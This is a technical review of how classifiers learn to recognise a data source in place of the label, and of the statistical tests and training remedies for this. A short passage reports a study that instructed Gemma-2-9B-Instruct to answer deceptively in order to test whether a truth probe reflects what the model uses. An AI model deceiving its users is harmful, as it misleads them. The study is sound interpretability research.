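Simulations show how large the resulting error can be. In *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014) simulated gene activity data for two groups of patients that did not differ, then added a technical difference between two batches of samples. They estimated each classifier's error by cross-validation, which repeats the random split so that each sample is tested once. When both batches contained the same mix of patients, the estimated error was about 50%, as expected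 for groups that do not differ. When each group had its own batch, the estimate was 0%, but the error on independent data was still about 50%. Correcting for the batch beforehand did not make the estimate reliable when batch and group were strongly linked.

*How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) reports a similar experiment, a simulation of identifying drones by their radio signals. The best achievable accuracy was set at about 65%. As a signal unique to each recording was strengthened, accuracy on a random split rose toward 100%, while accuracy on recordings absent from training fell to chance.

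Confidence intervals didn't reveal the problem with the mouse networks because they measure only the uncertainty from the limited number of test mice. The interval for the first network, 84.1–90.3%, describes its accuracy on more mice from the same mixture of studies. A larger test set would have narrowed the interval around the same misleading figure. Permutation tests can confirm that a score is better than chance, but a network that recognizes studies also passes them unless the test holds the study fixed.

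Adjusting the networks' confidence didn't help either. Schuler and Schuler used temperature scaling, which makes all of a network's probabilities more or less extreme without changing which label ranks first. The probabilities became more accurate on average, but the gene-label network still assigned 89.1% of its probability to labels from the mouse's own study. Setting aside its least certain predictions removed the two errors in which it predicted a label from another study and left nearly all its other errors, because it was highly confident in those.

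Removing duplicates is another common precaution. In the brain-scan collection, Vangala and colleagues found that 460 of 1,600 test images had near-copies in the training set. Leaving them out raised the networks' balanced accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. The link between source and diagnosis was still there, but a developer might take the small change as proof that the benchmark was sound.

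### A cohort in which the records can't predict the label

To find out what the network could learn without relying on the study each mouse came from, Schuler and Schuler built a matched cohort of 924 mice from seven studies. They sorted the mice into 16 groups by study, strain and age group, and chose equal numbers of mutants and controls of each sex within each group. They left out the strain panels and the studies with only mutants because these had nothing to match. As intended, a classifier that used only the matched records did no better than chance.

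They then retrained the mutant-versus-control network on this cohort three times, from different random starting points. Its AUC, averaged over the 16 groups, was 0.77–0.79, compared with 0.72 for the best landmark classifier. This lead was uncertain, since the confidence interval for the difference included zero in two of the three runs. In some groups, even a classifier using only overall skull size was nearly perfect, because the mutants were much smaller than the controls. The network's advantage was mostly in groups where size did not help.

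That advantage could come from details of shape that 94 landmarks miss, or from differences in scanning within a study, which affect image brightness but not landmark positions. MusMorph's scans came from three scanners, and the records don't show which scanner was used for each mouse. Litter and exact age were not matched either.

Leave-one-source-out evaluation trains a model on all sources but one and tests it on the one left out. When Schuler and Schuler did this with each of the seven studies in turn, the network's average AUC fell to 0.63–0.65, no better than the best simpler classifier. The Shh study shows one way transfer can fail. Its mutants had larger skulls than its controls, whereas mutants in the other studies had skulls that were smaller or similar in size. The network could tell Shh mutants from controls when its training data included some of those mutants, but otherwise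 did no better than chance, as though it had learned that a small skull indicates a mutation.

The poor transfer doesn't establish whether the network had learned biology. The network may have learned how a scanner's settings differed between groups in one study, which wouldn't help it in another. But mutations in different genes change the skull in different ways, so even if it had learned real effects, they might not transfer either. Distinguishing these explanations would require a record of the scanner and session for each mouse.

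### Which split supports which claim

Each way of dividing the data answers a different question. Schuler and Schuler recommend choosing the split to fit the claim:

| Claim | Suitable test | Result for the mouse skulls |
|---|---|---|
| The model works on new examples from the same sources | Random split | Accuracy of 87.2% (mutant or control) and 84.8% (gene label) |
| The model detects a difference that goes with the label rather than the source | Comparison within the same source and background | AUC of 0.77–0.79 in the matched cohort (mutant or control) |
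| The model works on a new source | Leave one source out | AUC of 0.63–0.65 (mutant or control); impossible for gene labels |

The first claim holds only while the sources keep supplying the same mix of labels. If one of the studies with many mutants later sent a batch of normal mice, the original network would probably call most of them mutants, even though it had trained on mice from that study. A biologist cares about the second claim, which a random split can't support. A label that occurs in only one study can support the second claim if that study has other labels or controls to compare it with, but it can't support the third, because leaving out the study leaves no examples of that label to learn from.

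For labels that occur in several sources, there is good evidence that leaving out whole sources gives a more realistic estimate of performance than splitting the data at random. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) used 103,438 heart recordings from five sources. They trained four kinds of model on four sources at a time and compared both estimates with the actual result on the fifth. Random cross-validation overestimated the AUC by 0.04–0.11 on average, depending on the model. Leaving one source out gave an average error between −0.03 and 0.004. Individual estimates could still be far off. For one network, the typical error was 0.14 with sources left out and 0.16 with random splits. A developer with data from only a few hospitals therefore gets an estimate that is about right on average but may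 be wrong for the next hospital.

A drop in performance is harder to interpret when there are only two sources. In *Confounding by geography and anticoagulant compromises proposed ALS diagnostic model and biomarkers*, Kornilov (2025) reanalyzed a blood test for the nerve disease ALS. All the Italian samples were in tubes with one anticoagulant, and all the American samples were in tubes with another. The AUC was 0.951 when the training and test sets each included both countries, and 0.774 when the model was trained on one country and tested on the other. The tubes may well explain part of the gap, but the American samples included only 40 ALS patients, and the mix of comparison patients differed between the countries. Kornilov also had to infer the country of each sample from other records.

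The right way to split a dataset into training and test sets depends on the task. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examines the UCR archive, a standard set of 128 datasets for classifying measurements taken over time. In one dataset, the task is to recognize hand movements, but all five participants appear in both the training and test sets. A score on that split doesn't measure how well a model would do with a new person. If the task were to recognize which participant made the movement, each person would have to appear in both sets. The audit found this kind of mismatch between split and task in 24 datasets. For another 65, the archive lacked the information needed to check.

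Missing records also limit the six checks, which can reveal a dependence only on something that someone recorded. Schuler and Schuler ask curators to publish a table of labels by source with every pooled collection, and ask contributing studies to supply about as many controls as cases. They caution that their collection is an extreme example, because each gene label appears in only one study. Nobody has measured how well the checks work when sources share more labels, and the checks include no threshold for deciding when a dependence is too strong to ignore.

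## Statistical tests and simulated shifts

The six checks on the mouse-skull networks show how closely predictions follow the source, but judging whether chance could produce the same pattern requires a statistical test. The analyst states a null hypothesis, such as "this model learned nothing except the source", and compares the model's actual score with the scores expected if the hypothesis is true. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the actual one. A small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis, but a large one may only mean there was too little data.

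### Shuffling labels within each source

A standard permutation test repeatedly shuffles the labels of the whole dataset and scores the model again. For the two hospitals, the shuffled scores average 50%, so a classifier that reads only the scanner mark easily passes with its 80%. A restricted permutation test shuffles labels only among examples from the same source. This breaks the direct link between input and label but keeps the link that runs through the source. The null hypothesis is that the algorithm learned nothing about the label beyond what the source reveals. Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning*, describes the procedure:

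1. Split the data into a training set and a test set.
2. In each set, shuffle the labels among examples from the same source, so that every source keeps its number of positive labels.
3. Train a new model on the shuffled training labels and score it on the shuffled test labels.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores that equal or beat the actual score.

In the two-hospital example, 400 of A's 500 patients are still labeled "sick" after the shuffle. The mark-based classifier predicts disease for all of A's patients and none of B's, so its accuracy stays at 80%. There is therefore no evidence that it learned anything beyond which hospital each patient came from.

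The sign-only classifier predicts disease for 62% of A's patients. After shuffling, a random 80% of A's patients are labeled "sick", so the classifier is right for 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.2 = 57.2% of them. The same holds for B. The classifier's actual score of 70% is far outside the range of the shuffled scores, which typically vary by about one percentage point, so it did learn something about the disease. Retraining on the shuffled labels changes neither classifier's shuffled score, because the mark and the sign are still the best predictors available to them.

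*Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a study that used phone sensors to detect Parkinson's disease from how people walk. The patients tended to be older than the healthy volunteers and included a larger share of women, and both age and sex affect walking. Two classifiers had AUCs above 0.81 on the test data. When the researchers shuffled within six groups defined by age and sex, the average AUC was still about 0.7. When they also matched patients and volunteers by age and sex, the average AUC after shuffling fell to 0.5, as expected if the classifiers could no longer benefit from those traits.

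The test result depends on how finely the analyst divides the sources. The shuffled AUC was much lower with two age bands than with three, because people within a wide band still differ in age and shuffling breaks that part of the link too. An analyst using two bands would have underestimated how much of the score age could explain. The same can happen when several scanners are grouped under one study's name.

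### The 2019 criticism

The 2018 papers also used the distance between the shuffled average and random guessing to measure how much the model had learned from the confounder. The sign-only classifier shows why this is wrong. Its shuffled average is 57.2% rather than 50%, so by this measure it had learned the hospital. But the classifier uses nothing except the sign, which is more common at A only because more of A's patients are sick.

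The same lead author made this criticism a year later. Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, worked out what the shuffled average measures when all the relationships are linear and each variable has a variance of 1. With Z as the confounder, the average covariance between a feature X and the shuffled labels is

(effect of Z on X) × (effect of Z on Y) + (effect of Y on X) × (effect of Z on Y)².

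Only the first term is the confounder's contribution to the link between X and Y. The second term comes from the disease's real effect on the feature, and it appears because the disease is more common in one group than in the other. The shuffled average therefore measures the confounder's contribution correctly only if the disease has no effect on the feature or, trivially, if the confounder and the disease are unrelated.

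For the sign-only classifier, the first term is zero because the hospital has no direct effect on the sign, so the whole shift from 50% comes from the disease. The correlation is 0.4 between disease and sign and 0.6 between hospital and disease, so the second term is 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144. When half of the patients are sick and the classifier predicts disease for half, a correlation of c corresponds to an accuracy of (1 + c)/2, which again gives 57.2%.

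The 2018 papers also gave a formula that estimates a model's score without confounding by rescaling the gap between its actual score and the shuffled average. For the sign-only classifier, the formula gives 66.5%, but the classifier is right 70% of the time whatever the disease rates are. The estimate for the Parkinson's classifiers, an AUC of about 0.66, may be wrong for the same reason. This problem does not affect the original test, which depends only on whether the actual score is higher than the shuffled ones.

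### The partial and full confounder tests

Spisak (2021), in *Statistical Quantification of Confounding Bias in Predictive Modelling*, the first version of the 2022 paper on confounding, separates two questions about a trained model:

- The partial confounder test has the null hypothesis f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, or that the predictions don't depend on the source among cases with the same label. Rejecting it means that the model's output carries information about the source that the label does not explain.
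- The full confounder test has the null hypothesis f(X) ⊥ Y | Z, or that the predictions don't depend on the label among cases from the same source. Rejecting it means that the model learned something beyond the source.

For the partial test, the program estimates how the source depends on the label, then rearranges the source names many times while preserving this relationship. With two hospitals and two labels, this roughly amounts to shuffling hospital names among patients with the same label. After each rearrangement, the program calculates R² between the predictions and the rearranged names. The p-value is the share of these values at least as large as the R² for the original names. The full test rearranges the labels instead, much like a restricted permutation but without retraining the model.

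The table gives the actual R² for the two classifiers, followed by the typical value after shuffling:

| Test | Mark-based classifier | Sign-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Partial (predictions and hospital, label fixed) | 1.00, compared with 0.13: reject | 0.06, compared with 0.06: don't reject |
| Full (predictions and disease, hospital fixed) | 0.36, compared with 0.36: don't reject | 0.16, compared with 0.02: reject |

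Both tests give the correct result for both classifiers. The partial test does not flag the sign-only classifier, which the method based on the shuffled average would have wrongly flagged as having learned the hospital.

The full test can give different results for a model's decisions and its probabilities. The model that received both the mark and the sign made the same decisions as the mark-based classifier, so a full test on those decisions would detect no dependence on anything but the hospital. But the sign raised the model's predicted probability of disease from 63% to 90% at A and from 10% to 37% at B, so a full test on the probabilities would detect that the model had also learned the sign.

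Spisak designed the tests around a theorem by Shah and colleagues, which implies that no test of conditional independence can keep false alarms rare for every kind of data and still detect real dependence. Every such test therefore needs some assumptions. Spisak's tests assume a model of how the source and the label are related, which researchers often understand fairly well, but they assume nothing about the distribution of the predictions. In simulations, the false alarm rate stayed near the intended 5% except with extremely skewed data. Partial rank correlation, a common alternative, gave too many false alarms even when relationships were only slightly curved.

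Sample size matters more. With 1,000 cases, the partial test detected a confounder responsible for about 4% of the variation in predictions in 94–100% of simulations. With 100 cases, it did so in only 17–54%. A nonsignificant result on a small test set is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use the source.

Spisak also applied the tests to models trained on brain scans. One model predicted fluid intelligence, and the partial test showed that its predictions depended on when in the project each person was scanned, even among people with the same intelligence score (p < 0.0001). Few researchers had considered the scan date a confounder. Spisak suggests that different kinds of people may have volunteered as the project became better known.

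Another model predicted autism diagnoses from scans made at many centers. The center explained 1.9% of the variation in diagnoses but 16.9% of the variation in the model's predictions, and the partial test again rejected independence. After an attempt to remove the effect of head movement during the scan, the model depended on movement even more than before, in the opposite direction. The full test found no evidence that the corrected model had learned anything else (p = 0.1).

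A rejection by the partial test does not always mean the model has a spurious dependence. As explained earlier, the sign-only classifier would fail the test if A's patients had more severe disease than B's, and the right condition to test depends on whether the input causes the label. The p-value also doesn't measure harm, since a large enough test set makes even a trivial dependence statistically significant.

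### Why the tests need overlap

All these tests compare cases that share a source but differ in label, or share a label but differ in source. If all of hospital A's patients are sick and all of hospital B's are healthy, shuffling labels within each hospital changes nothing, and neither does shuffling hospital names within each label. Every shuffled score equals the actual score, so both of Spisak's tests give a p-value of 1 for any model. A careless reader could wrongly conclude from the partial test that the model ignores the hospital, and from the full test that it uses only the hospital.

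A few exceptions help very little. Suppose one of A's 500 patients is healthy. The full test can now shuffle A's labels, but the sign-only classifier's score depends on whether the patient who receives the label "healthy" lacks the sign. About 30% of A's patients lack it, so the p-value cannot fall below about 0.30, however well the classifier detects the disease. The tests' power depends on the number of patients in the rarer combinations, not the total number.

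### Resampling the test set

A developer can also ask how much accuracy a model would lose if the link between source and label changed. Tan and colleagues simulate this by resampling: they draw test sets from existing data in which positive labels are more or less common in each source, while half of all examples remain positive and half come from each source. They describe the strength and direction of the link by

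log α = log₁₀ [P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) / P(Y = 1 | Z = 0)].

At zero, the label is equally common in both sources. At −0.6, it is about four times as common in source 0, since 10^−0.6 is about 1/4. For the two hospitals, with A as source 1, the training data have a log α of 0.6 and the full reversal has −0.6:

| log α | Sick at A | Sick at B | Accuracy using the mark | Accuracy using the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
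| 1.0 | 91% | 9% | 91% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 70% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| −0.6 | 20% | 80% | 20% | 70% |
| −1.0 | 9% | 91% | 9% | 70% |

The measure is a ratio, so its values can be compared only between datasets with the same overall rates. Disease rates of 4% and 1% also give a log α of 0.6, but the scanner mark would then be little help in predicting which patients are sick.

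In experiments reported in May 2026, Tan and colleagues trained the language model BERT at a log α of −0.6 and tested it at values from −1 to 1. With standard training, no saved version of a model did nearly as well on the reversed mixture, at 0.6, as on the original mixture, at −0.6. Accuracy on the original mixture was high from early in training, while accuracy on the reversed mixture rose slowly or fell. The pattern also appeared when the variable was a patient's sex, a mention of race or a text's genre instead of a data source.

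Second, worst-group accuracy on the original mixture did not predict worst-group accuracy after the shift. Runs that differed only in their random seed had similar scores before the shift and very different scores after it. Five runs of one method cover a narrow range of scores, so this is limited evidence about models in general. But the ranking can reverse, as in the hospital example, where the classifier that scores higher in training conditions scores far lower than the other after the swap.

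Third, log α at test time did predict worst-group accuracy. Linear fits had R² values of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 on the three tasks with different data sources.

This last result is less surprising than it looks. For a fixed model, accuracy at hospital A is

r × (share of A's sick patients it detects) + (1 − r) × (share of A's healthy patients it clears),

where r is the share of A's patients who are sick. Resampling changes r but not the two shares, so accuracy at each hospital is a straight line in r and nearly a straight line in log α. For the mark-based classifier, a straight line fits the curve from −1 to 1 with an R² of 0.99. The useful information is the slope, which is steep for the mark-based classifier and zero for the sign-only one.

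By the same arithmetic, the reversal would not change accuracy within a combination of source and label, such as healthy patients at A, except by chance. Tan and colleagues' "groups" in these results therefore seem to be the sources rather than these combinations, and their worst-group scores of 83%, 51% and 37% after the reversal are probably accuracies at the worse of the two sources.

A developer can also draw the curve without resampling, by measuring accuracy in each of the four combinations of hospital and disease and putting the results in the formula. Resampling can discard most of the data. When Tan and colleagues kept the overall rates fixed, they were left with only 6,996 of 51,847 texts for detecting hate speech. Resampling is still useful for measures such as AUC that can't be calculated from the four accuracies alone.

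The simulation changes only how common each label is at each source, so it can't show what happens if a hospital buys a new scanner or a new hospital joins. Tan and colleagues trained at only one value of log α. They recommend testing shifts in both directions, because models can respond differently to each direction. They suggest using the fitted line to estimate a deployed model's accuracy from the log α of incoming data, but this requires recent labels from each source.

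### Testing whether a model uses information it contains

The tests so far use only a model's outputs. A developer with access to the model's internal states can train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the source from them. If the probe does no better than chance, the source may be absent from those states, or the probe may be too simple to find it. If the probe succeeds, the states contain information about the source, but the model may not use it. For example, Compton and colleagues' disease detectors could distinguish even hospitals absent from the training data, whose disease rates they could not have learned.

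*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, gives several reasons for caution about probes. A probe may detect something that only correlates with the property of interest, later layers of the model may ignore what the probe reads, and a very flexible probe can fit noise.

An intervention gives better evidence that a model uses a variable. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the internal states of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers told the model to answer deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an internal state into many simpler features. They ranked these features by how closely each matched the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

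Removing features that appeared in both rankings changed the model's answer for 13–27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The difference was smaller, 12.2% compared with 8.5%, when the features were chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other. This probe detected whether statements were true, but a probe could similarly detect which hospital the data came from using features that have little effect on the model's answer.

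A probe can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing some parts of the internal state changed the answer even though probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from other parts that no longer affected the answer.

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a test in which the developer retrains a model several times, with an added component that makes an attribute, such as a patient's age, easier or harder to read from the model's internal states. If differences in performance between groups grow and shrink with the attribute's readability, the model is probably using the attribute rather than encoding it only incidentally. The test is reliable only if readability varies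 widely across the retrained versions, and it shows whether a shortcut is present but not how much it matters.

### Editing a suspected feature

The simplest intervention is to change the input. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on the scanner mark could paste A's mark over B's on every scan from B. The mark-based classifier would change its prediction from healthy to sick for all 500 patients, and the sign-only classifier would change none of its predictions. This directly tests whether predictions depend on the mark, and it works even if all of A's patients are sick and all of B's are healthy.

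Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) use such edits to compute a "spurious score" in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They start with images that lack a signal and that the model does not assign to the class associated with it. They then add the signal, and the score is the share of these images that the model now assigns to that class. The score would be 1 for the mark-based classifier and 0 for the sign-only one.

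A low score rules out dependence only on the feature that the developer edited. Removing the metal token from Zech and colleagues' chest radiographs, for example, would not have stopped a model from identifying the hospital. An edit can also introduce unintended changes, such as a visible edge around a pasted mark.

### Explanation methods and unknown signals

Explanation methods are supposed to show what a model relied on, so in principle they could remove the need to guess the right feature. Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds. Feature attribution produces a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. Concept activation measures how strongly predictions depend on a user-defined concept. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most affected a prediction.

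In datasets of hand radiographs, knee radiographs and dog photos, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images. They then used the spurious score to select models that definitely relied on the added signal and others that did not.

Heat maps and concept activation could detect the signal when it was visible and the researchers knew what it was, but both did poorly with the blur. Heat maps also highlighted the tag on hand radiographs for models that didn't use it. Their similarity to a heat map marking only the tag was 0.46–0.61 for these models and 0.65–0.81 for models that did use the tag, where 1 means the images are identical.

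Detecting the problem is harder when a developer doesn't suspect the signal and looks only at images without it. On such hand radiographs, the heat maps of sound and defective models had a similarity of 0.35–0.39 with three of the four methods, which is weak on Adebayo and colleagues' scale. The heat maps therefore differed, but a developer usually has only one model and no sound version to compare it to, and a difference between heat maps doesn't show what the problem is.

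Their study with 200 people is more convincing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who weren't warned about possible spurious signals gave the defective model a median rating of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with none. Among those who were warned, only the group using concept activation tended to reject it, with a median of 2. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. The experiments used only images and tested only methods available by 2022, so newer methods might do better.

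### Searching for features automatically

A developer can also automate the search for suspects and then test each one with edits. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, published such a method for text classifiers in August 2026. It has three main steps:

1. A language model reads unlabeled training examples and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
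2. The program keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the training data and again in another part.
3. For patterns that pass a check of the classifier's errors, a language model edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, the program concludes that the classifier uses the pattern.

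The search was tested on MNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It found ten patterns. BERT used nine of them, while RoBERTa, a related model with more extensive pretraining, used six. One pattern paired a word such as "always" in the first sentence with a word such as "never" in the second. Neither model used this pattern, although the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high with it as without it (an odds ratio of 10). A strong association in the data is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned a shortcut.

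As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the method on two collections of film reviews. The patterns most strongly associated with the labels were words that express sentiment, which are legitimate evidence. The program could test 13 of these words, and the model showed no dependence on any of them when the edits preserved the sentiment. This control used one model and one training run. In a separate check of 100 accepted edits from the main experiments, 94 preserved the correct label.

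The method can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, so it would miss a publisher's general style or the topics that a website favors. It also often removes several patterns in one edit, and the measured effect is then an upper limit for each pattern's effect. These are serious limitations for detecting a data source, because Mansour and Heckel found that networks could identify text datasets without relying on any single feature.

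### When nobody recorded the source

A developer who doesn't know where each example came from can still edit suspected marks or search for patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava searched a collection of online comments and found words that identified six of eight demographic groups, without using the groups' labels. Their search missed the other two groups, men and women.

The statistical tests and resampling need at least a proxy for the source. The scan date can serve as one, as in the intelligence study, and so can the file properties that distinguished the brain-scan collections. An imperfect proxy affects the two confounder tests differently. Suppose a file property identifies the right hospital 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the disease. For the mark-based classifier, R² between the predictions and the property is 0.64, compared with about 0.08 after shuffling within each label.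 The partial test therefore still detects the dependence, and it still does not flag the sign-only classifier.

When the analyst shuffles labels among patients with the same file property, some labels move between hospitals, and the mark-based classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 69%. Its accuracy on the unshuffled labels then looks better than the source can explain, so the full test wrongly suggests that the classifier has learned about the disease when it has learned only to recognize the hospital.

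## Removing the dependence

Deleting the hospital's name from the input rarely solves the problem, because a network can usually recognize the hospital from the scan itself. The main remedies instead change the training data, how the model computes its predictions, or the training objective, so that recognizing the hospital no longer affects those predictions. Most require a record of which hospital each training example came from, but don't need this information for new cases.

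### Rebalancing the training data

Downsampling discards examples at random until every combination of source and label is equally common. In the two-hospital data, the rarest combinations are healthy patients at A and sick patients at B, with 100 of each. Keeping 100 patients from each of the four combinations leaves 400 of the 1,000 records:

| | Sick, with T | Sick, without T | Healthy, with T | Healthy, without T |
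|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (S shows A) | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Hospital B (S shows B) | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The two rows are now identical, so the scanner mark no longer helps predict disease. A model trained on these records learns that the chance of disease is 70% with the sign and 30% without it, whichever mark the scan has. It is right for 70% of patients, however the disease rates later change. If the original rates persist, removing the dependence lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points.

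Upsampling keeps every record and repeats the rarer ones. Reweighting has a similar effect by multiplying each example's loss by P(Y)P(Z)/P(Y, Z). For a healthy patient at A this is 0.25/0.1 = 2.5, and for a sick patient at A it is 0.25/0.4 = 0.625, so each combination counts as 250 patients. But a large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, in which case the weights make little difference. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which discarding common examples helped such networks and giving extra weight to rare ones did not.

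Balancing equalizes only the variables the developer counts. In the earlier example where three-quarters of A's sick patients had severe disease but only a quarter of B's did, the sign appeared in 80% of sick patients at A and 60% at B. If the developer balances only "sick" and "healthy", a scan without the sign has a 22% chance of disease at A and a 36% chance at B. The mark alone no longer predicts disease, but a model can still improve its probabilities by combining the mark with the sign.

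*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) argues that balancing data is not equivalent to deleting an arrow from the causal diagram, and that it can interfere with other remedies that rely on the diagram. The paper therefore advises against balancing data without first considering how they arose.

### Back-door adjustment

Landeiro and Culotta adapted another remedy, back-door adjustment, from causal inference. The developer trains a model that receives both the input and the source. At test time, when the source is unknown, the program computes a prediction for each possible source and averages them:

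adjusted P(y | x) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z).

P(z) is each source's overall share of the training data. The law of total probability would use P(z | x) instead, which gives more weight to sources that are more likely given the input. With P(z), the weights are the same for every input, so evidence about the source no longer affects them.

Suppose someone has cropped the mark out of the scans. For a scan with the sign, the model predicts 0.903 if the hospital is A and 0.368 if it is B. Each hospital supplied half of the scans, so the adjusted prediction is 0.5 × 0.903 + 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.636. For a scan without the sign, it is 0.364. These probabilities are less extreme than the 0.7 and 0.3 from rebalanced data, because averaging two hospitals' predictions is not the same as equalizing their disease rates. But both methods lead to the same decisions, which are right for 70% of patients.

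The method fails if the mark is still on the scan. The formula then requires the chance of disease for a scan that has A's mark but came from B, and no such scan exists. Two models can therefore fit the training data equally well but give different averages. A model that has learned to use only the mark predicts 0.903 for both values of the hospital field, so its average is also 0.903. If the model has instead learned to use only the field, the average is 0.636.

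Landeiro and Culotta push the model toward using the field. They use logistic regression with a penalty on the squares of the weights, and they enter the field as 10 instead of 1. The field then needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, so using it incurs a smaller penalty than using the mark. If the mark is entered as 1 and the penalty is weak, the field accounts for 100/101, or about 99%, of the hospital's effect.

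This worked well in their experiment on predicting whether Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. Adjustment shrank the weights of words associated with gender, such as "makeup" and "bestie", almost to zero, but "brooklyn" and "dodgers" kept most of their influence. The adjusted classifier was about 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression when the link between gender and city changed greatly, and at most about 2 points less accurate when the link did not change.

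Ding and colleagues tested the method on the clinical notes about drug abuse. In training, half of the University of Washington notes were positive but only a fifth of the MIMIC notes were. As positive notes became more common in the MIMIC test data, the adjusted classifier scored higher than ordinary logistic regression, by up to 0.06 on a ranking score where 1 is perfect. When they became even rarer there, logistic regression scored higher by 0.01–0.02. A robust model would be expected to lose in the second case, because that shift strengthened the link between source and label learned in training, which helped a classifier that relied on it.

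Back-door adjustment has done worse with networks that learn their own features. Tan and colleagues tried it with BERT at its default settings, and it scored below standard training on three of five datasets. For drug abuse, worst-group accuracy after a reversal was 52%, compared with 83% for standard training. They say the method was not designed for such networks and left it out of their main comparison.

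Adjustment also depends on accurate records. In one of Landeiro and Culotta's experiments, it raised the F1 score from 0.78 to 0.82 when every user's gender was recorded correctly. Most of this gain disappeared as they made more of the records wrong.

### Counterfactual invariance and its two conditions

Other methods make insensitivity to the source an explicit goal of training. Let X(z) be the scan that a patient would have had at hospital z, with everything else about the patient unchanged. A model f is counterfactually invariant if

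f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of hospitals z and z′.

A developer can't check this equation directly because each patient normally has a scan from only one hospital, but they can use ordinary data to test the conditions that Veitch and colleagues derived. An invariant model satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y if the label causes the input, as with the two hospitals, and f(X) ⊥ Z if the input causes the label and a common cause links the label to Z.

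The second case differs, as we can see from the model that predicts from a review's text whether readers will vote it helpful, where Z is the review's tone. Suppose the model uses only the amount of detail, which is unrelated to tone. Its predictions are unrelated to tone across all reviews, but not among helpful reviews. Upbeat reviews are more often about books, and book buyers readily vote reviews helpful, so an upbeat review needs less detail to be voted helpful. Requiring independence among reviews with the same label would penalize this model even though it ignores tone.

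If the link between Z and the label Y is purely spurious and comes from a selection rule rather than a common cause, the right condition is f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, even when the input causes the label.

Enforcing the wrong condition can create the dependence it was meant to remove. If a developer requires f(X) ⊥ Z for the two hospitals, the model has to predict disease for the same share of patients at each, say half. The most accurate way to do this is to predict disease for 250 of A's 310 patients with the sign, and for all 190 of B's patients with the sign plus 60 of the 310 without it. The model then has to use the mark to give different predictions for patients whose scans otherwise look alike. At the training rates, it is right for 60% of patients, compared with 70% when predicting from the sign alone.

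Veitch and colleagues saw a similar effect in product reviews. They trained BERT to predict whether a product was tagged as clothing, a case where the label causes the text. They then tested the model by swapping positive and negative adjectives. Penalizing violations of f(X) ⊥ Z made the predictions more sensitive to these swaps, while the correct penalty made them less sensitive.

Rebalancing the data so that the label is equally common at every source removes part of the conflict, because any model that satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y then also satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z.

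### Training methods that pursue invariance

An invariance penalty adds a measure of the violation to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty.

Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of distance between two distributions. For the two hospitals, the right penalty is the MMD between the model's outputs for sick patients at A and at B, plus the same for healthy patients. The number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for invariance. On a dataset of sentence pairs where the word "not" was linked to the label "contradiction", the correct penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and slightly lowered overall accuracy. When λ was too large, the model satisfied both conditions by giving every pair the same label, which made it useless.

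Adversarial training replaces the distance with a second network, which learns to identify the source from the main network's internal features. The main network learns to predict the label while making the second network fail. The basic version, DANN, aims for f(X) ⊥ Z. A conditional version, CDANN, also gives the second network the label, so the main network has to remove only the differences between sources among examples with the same label. This version aims for f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

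Group-robust training minimizes the loss of whichever group the model currently does worst on. The result depends on the choice of groups. If the groups are combinations of hospital and disease, the method heavily penalizes the mark-based classifier, which is wrong about every healthy patient at A. If the groups are just the two hospitals, the method changes nothing, because the model that uses both mark and sign has a log loss of 0.645 bits at each hospital and no other model does better at either. GroupDRO, the version that Tan and colleagues describe, uses the sources as groups.

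Invariant risk minimization (IRM) has a similar limitation when the input completely reveals the source. It looks for features that allow the same final classifier to be optimal at every source. The sign alone doesn't qualify, because it means a 90% chance of disease at hospital A and a 37% chance at hospital B. Adding the mark solves this, since a single classifier that uses both can give the right probability at each hospital. IRM, applied exactly, would therefore keep the mark.

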